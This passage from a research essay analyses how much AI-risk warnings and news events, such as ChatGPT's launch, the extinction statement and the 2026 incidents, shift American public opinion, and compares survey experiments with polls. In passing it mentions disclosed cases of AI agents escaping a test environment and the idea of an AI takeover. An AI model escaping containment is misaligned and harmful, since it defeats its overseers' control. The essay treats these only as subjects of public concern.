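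Kestin and Soares could easily have improved the study by asking a random half of the audience to answer before the talk and the other half afterwards. This would have removed the effect of answering the same question twice, but not the social pressure. The audience would still have been atypical, since 93% of the matched participants already agreed with the extinction statement before Soares spoke, compared with 59% of Americans in June 2023.

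### Events and experiments side by side

The table lists the experiments, the talk and the shocks, and gives the effect per exposed person where it can be calculated from the data. The last column marks the estimates that cannot be used for comparison.

| Exposure and outcome | Time until measurement | Change | Share exposed | Effect per exposed person | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages of warnings (Hou and colleagues): AI's impact on society | minutes | −0.50 on a 5-point scale | nearly all | about 16 points more negative answers | yes, but the conversion is rough |
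| Five headlines (Hoes and Gilardi): AI's capability to cause catastrophe | minutes | +0.25 to +0.28 on a 5-point scale | nearly all | the same | yes |
| Longer descriptions (Travis M.): average concern | minutes | +0.14 on a 5-point scale | nearly all | the same | only for added detail |
| Information for parents: AI's effect on quantitative skills | same survey | 0.43 standard deviations | nearly all | the same | yes, but on a narrow subject |
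| Using ChatGPT (Haslberger and colleagues): AI is a serious threat to humanity | minutes | −10 points | nearly all | −10 points | yes, for account holders |
| Harvard talk: average estimate of the probability of catastrophe | minutes | +6 points | all | +6 points | **no**: no control group |
| ChatGPT's launch: decisions by AI not acceptable at all (Switzerland) | 8 months | +6 points | 96% | +6.5 points | **no**: GPT-4 and the 2023 warnings also intervened |
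| Extinction statement: worry about AI in daily life | 3 days | +3 points | unknown | – | **no**: other warnings in the same weeks |
| OpenAI board crisis: good if AI progress slowed | 6 weeks | −6 points | unknown | – | **no**: long gap, possible change of survey supplier |
| DeepSeek's R1: AI products make me nervous | 1–2 days | +4 points | 43% | – | **no**: baseline almost 14 months old |
| September 2026 warnings: AI's impact on society is negative | up to 12 days | +3 points | 39% to 69% | +4.3 to +7.7 points | partly: short gap, but the rise may be chance |

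Even the sound rows don't all measure the same thing. The Harvard figure is a change in an average probability, while the figure for ChatGPT use is a change in the share of people who agree with a statement. If everyone raised their estimate of catastrophe from 10% to 16%, the average would rise by 6 points, but the share who thought catastrophe more likely than not would stay at zero.

The September 2026 warnings have the closest match among the experiments. The Reuters/Ipsos poll and the experiment by Hou and colleagues used nearly the same question, whether AI's impact on society is positive or negative. But the poll reports the share of people who answer "negative", while the experiment reports an average on a five-point scale, so one result needs converting before the two can be compared.

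The conversion starts by dividing the experimental effect by the standard deviation of the answers. The published table gives only averages, but 1.2 is a reasonable guess for a five-point scale:

0.50 / 1.2 = 0.42 standard deviations.

In August, 36% of Americans called AI's impact negative. If opinions follow a bell curve, these people lie beyond a cut-off 0.36 standard deviations on the negative side of the average. Moving everyone 0.42 standard deviations in the negative direction would put 52% of people beyond the same cut-off. Reading the warnings would therefore raise the share of negative answers by

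52% − 36% = 16 points.

A standard deviation of 1.0 would give 20 points, and one of 1.4 would give 14.

If the September news raised exposure by 39 points, the lower of the two figures in the table, the experiment predicts a change across the whole population of

0.39 × 16 = 6.2 points.

The poll recorded a change of 3 points. That is 7.7 points per exposed person, compared with 16 in the experiment, so the warnings appear to have been about half as effective in the news.

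This difference is quite uncertain. The interval around the 7.7 points runs from about −3 to 18, which includes the experiment's 16 points. If nobody had followed such calls before September, the estimate per exposed person would be 4.3 points, with an interval from about −2 to 10, and the experiment's effect would be clearly larger. The evidence for a gap therefore depends on how many people had already heard similar warnings, which no pollster had asked about.

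For the extinction statement, we can only estimate the event's effect from the experiment's. With the same guess about the standard deviation, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines would move about 8 people in 100 from one side to the other on a question that splits opinion evenly. If 40% of Americans had read coverage of the statement as closely as participants read the headlines, national opinion would have shifted by about 3 points. The smallest change that Rethink Priorities' polls in April and June 2023 could reliably detect was slightly larger than that, so they might have missed the effect even if the headlines were just as persuasive outside the experiment.

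### Why a warning may have less effect in the news

Barabas and Jerit most directly tested whether experimental effects carry over to real events, by comparing survey experiments with natural experiments on the same topics. In the survey experiments, information about Medicare and immigration changed what people knew and thought. Real government announcements had no clear effect on the public as a whole. Among people whose news sources had reported the same facts, the effects were smaller than in the survey experiments and sometimes went in the opposite direction.

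That is good reason to expect a gap for AI too, but not to assume a particular size. Barabas and Jerit's estimate for the Medicare warning has an interval from about −5 to 31 points, which is too wide to decide whether to cut an experimental effect by a third or by three-quarters. Medicare's finances were also a more familiar subject than an AI system escaping its test environment.

Differences in attention are the most obvious cause of a gap. Dividing by the share exposed corrects for people who missed the news, but not for people who paid little attention to it. Hou and colleagues' participants answered three questions after each article, and the researchers dropped anyone who got more than two of the nine wrong. The people who followed the September news may include many who saw only a headline. If half of the newly exposed people learned almost nothing, the other half would be 19.5% of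 the public, and the average effect on them would be 3 / 0.195 ≈ 15 points, almost the same as in the experiment.

Experiments also show people more material. Seven or eight pages of warnings are more than most people read about AI in a week. But the experiments suggest that the effect grows more slowly than the amount of reading, since five headlines had about half the effect of three long extracts on scales of the same width. The outcomes differ, so the comparison is rough, but seeing a few headlines in September may have had a good part of the effect of reading the extracts.

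A warning in the news also competes with other messages. Hou and colleagues' participants read nothing that disputed the warnings, whereas Americans in September 2026 also heard the president call them a hoax. How much a reply weakens a warning probably depends on the poll question. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey in which 1,202 American adults read arguments on both sides. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against testing and auditing AI programs convincing, and between 77% and 84% found those in favour convincing. Afterwards, 79% wanted the government to test AI programs that make important decisions about people, compared with 81% in 2024.

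The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also paired most policy options with the strongest objection to them, and found that support for oversight persisted when the question changed. The institute campaigns for such oversight, but its result agrees with the university's. Neither survey compared people who saw objections with a random group who did not, so they can't measure how much the objections mattered. But they make it unlikely that support for regulation depends on people hearing only one side. Belief that AI could cause extinction may change more easily, because fewer people have a settled view of it.

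The timing of measurement also differs. Hou and colleagues, Hoes and Gilardi, and Haslberger and colleagues all measured opinion in the same session as the exposure, while the September poll reached some people twelve days after the best-known warning. If an effect of 16 points halved every ten days, about 7 points would remain after twelve days, which is close to the 7.7 points that the poll implies. Researchers could measure the actual rate of decay by questioning participants in an experiment again two weeks later.

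Either inattention or fading alone could explain the whole gap. If both had worked at full strength, they would have reduced the predicted rise in the poll from about 6 points to between 1 and 2, and something else would have had to offset them to produce the larger rise the poll measured. The poll is too imprecise to rule out a true rise of only 1 to 2 points, but it also doesn't show that real warnings have every weakness at once.

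### Exposure before the experiment

Pretreatment is exposure to a message in ordinary life before an experiment delivers it. It shrinks the effect that the experiment can find, because the control group has heard the message too. In the simplest case, people who have already heard it don't move any further, and

effect found = (1 − share already exposed) × effect on a newcomer.

If a warning moves people by 10 points, but only the first time they hear it, an experiment in which 40% of participants had already heard it would find an average effect of 6 points. A researcher who compared that with the effect of an event that brought the warning to people for the first time would conclude that the event was unusually persuasive, even though the warning was equally persuasive in both cases.

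Most experiments on AI risk took place after the public had heard a lot about it. Hoes and Gilardi began theirs in February 2024, eight months after the extinction statement. By October 2025, 74% of participants in Travis M.'s study described their knowledge of AI as at least moderate, and Travis M. suggests that many may already have had stable views. This earlier exposure, known as pretreatment, could explain why longer descriptions had so little effect, but so could high initial concern, which leaves less room for an increase.

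In the Harvard results, the talk moved newcomers by 12 points and well-informed people by 3. Earlier persuasion doesn't seem to explain the difference. If earlier exposure had persuaded the well-informed, they should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, but familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the talk. Perhaps the well-informed had heard objections as well as warnings, or had thought about the question for longer and held firmer views.

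Pretreatment could also help measure the effect of a shock. Hou and colleagues finished collecting answers in May 2026, two months before the laboratories disclosed their incidents. They could now give the same warnings to a similar sample and compare the control group's answers and the effect of the warnings with the spring results. If the control group were more negative and the warnings had less effect, people would probably have absorbed similar information from the news. If neither had changed, people would probably have retained little new information from the September coverage.

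### Only the events that made news

Researchers choose the text in an experiment in advance, but they tend to study an event because it attracted attention, which leaves out events such as an open letter that got little coverage. The events in the table are therefore likely to have had larger effects than AI news usually does, and an average of their effects would overstate the effect to expect from the next warning.

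Selective publication can exaggerate event effects further. With a standard error of 2 points, a change is statistically significant only if it is at least 4 points. If many AI events each shift opinion by 1 point and pollsters report only the significant increases, every reported effect will be at least four times too large. If inattention or fading makes event effects smaller than experimental effects, this bias would hide part of the difference.

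A study of climate protests, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, avoids picking events because they were striking. Researchers collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, giving articles with more readers a higher chance of selection. They showed each article to about 26 people and compared the 2,573 readers with 649 people who read none. Among other results, readers were more likely to mention the environment as an important issue.

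The same design would work well for AI. A sample of a year's AI news would include product launches, lawsuits and medical discoveries as well as warnings, and the average effect would show whether a typical article makes people more worried. Participants would still have to read each article, and their opinions would still be measured immediately afterwards. But the design would show whether the usual choice of texts, such as Hou and colleagues' three alarming extracts, makes AI news look more frightening than it is.

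### Why experiments may understate real events

An experiment usually delivers its message once, while a major news story continues for weeks. Imagine that one week's coverage raises concern by 4 points among those who follow it, and that half of the effect disappears by the following week. If each new week adds another 4 points, the total approaches

4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 points,

twice the effect of a single week. Pretreatment suggests that later stories would add less than the first, so this is probably too high. Still, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that gradual, repeated exposure could have effects that a single session misses.

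News also reaches people through friends, relatives and colleagues whose judgement they trust. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s and 1950s, by Paul Lazarsfeld, Elihu Katz and others, in which conversations with respected members of a community influenced voters more than the mass media did. A survey participant who reads about AI alone on a screen has no such conversations. If a woman's brother works in software and tells her the warnings are serious, he may persuade her more than seven pages by strangers would. He may equally tell her they are nonsense, so conversation can weaken a warning as well as strengthen it.

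Real events also involve particular people. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Their concern rose whichever story they read, but it rose more when the story described an identifiable victim than when it gave statistics, apparently because readers found the victim's story more vivid. A researcher who quits a leading laboratory is likewise easier to picture than a probability of extinction, though the researcher is not a victim.

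An event can also be evidence in itself. Readers of a description of what AI agents might do have to trust the writer, whereas the disclosures of July 2026 concerned things that agents had already done. Travis M. suggests that people might become more concerned if some of the hypothetical dangers occurred, even though longer descriptions of them had little effect. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected viewers partly because many people remembered bombed cities, while nothing in human experience resembles a takeover by AI. The July incidents gave people a real case to think of, though they were far from a takeover.

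The best evidence that events can match or exceed experiments comes from Pew's polls. At most, everyone in the country was newly exposed to ChatGPT and the warnings that followed, so if those events caused the whole 14-point rise in concern in 2023, the average effect per exposed person was

14 / 1.00 = 14 points or more.

That is close to the 16 points estimated for readers of the warnings in 2026, and larger than the 8 or so for readers of headlines. The rise also lasted three years, whereas the experiments measured opinion for less than an hour. The rise can't be attributed to any single event, but someone who had seen only the experiments and reduced their effects to allow for inattention and fading would not have predicted a change that large or that durable.
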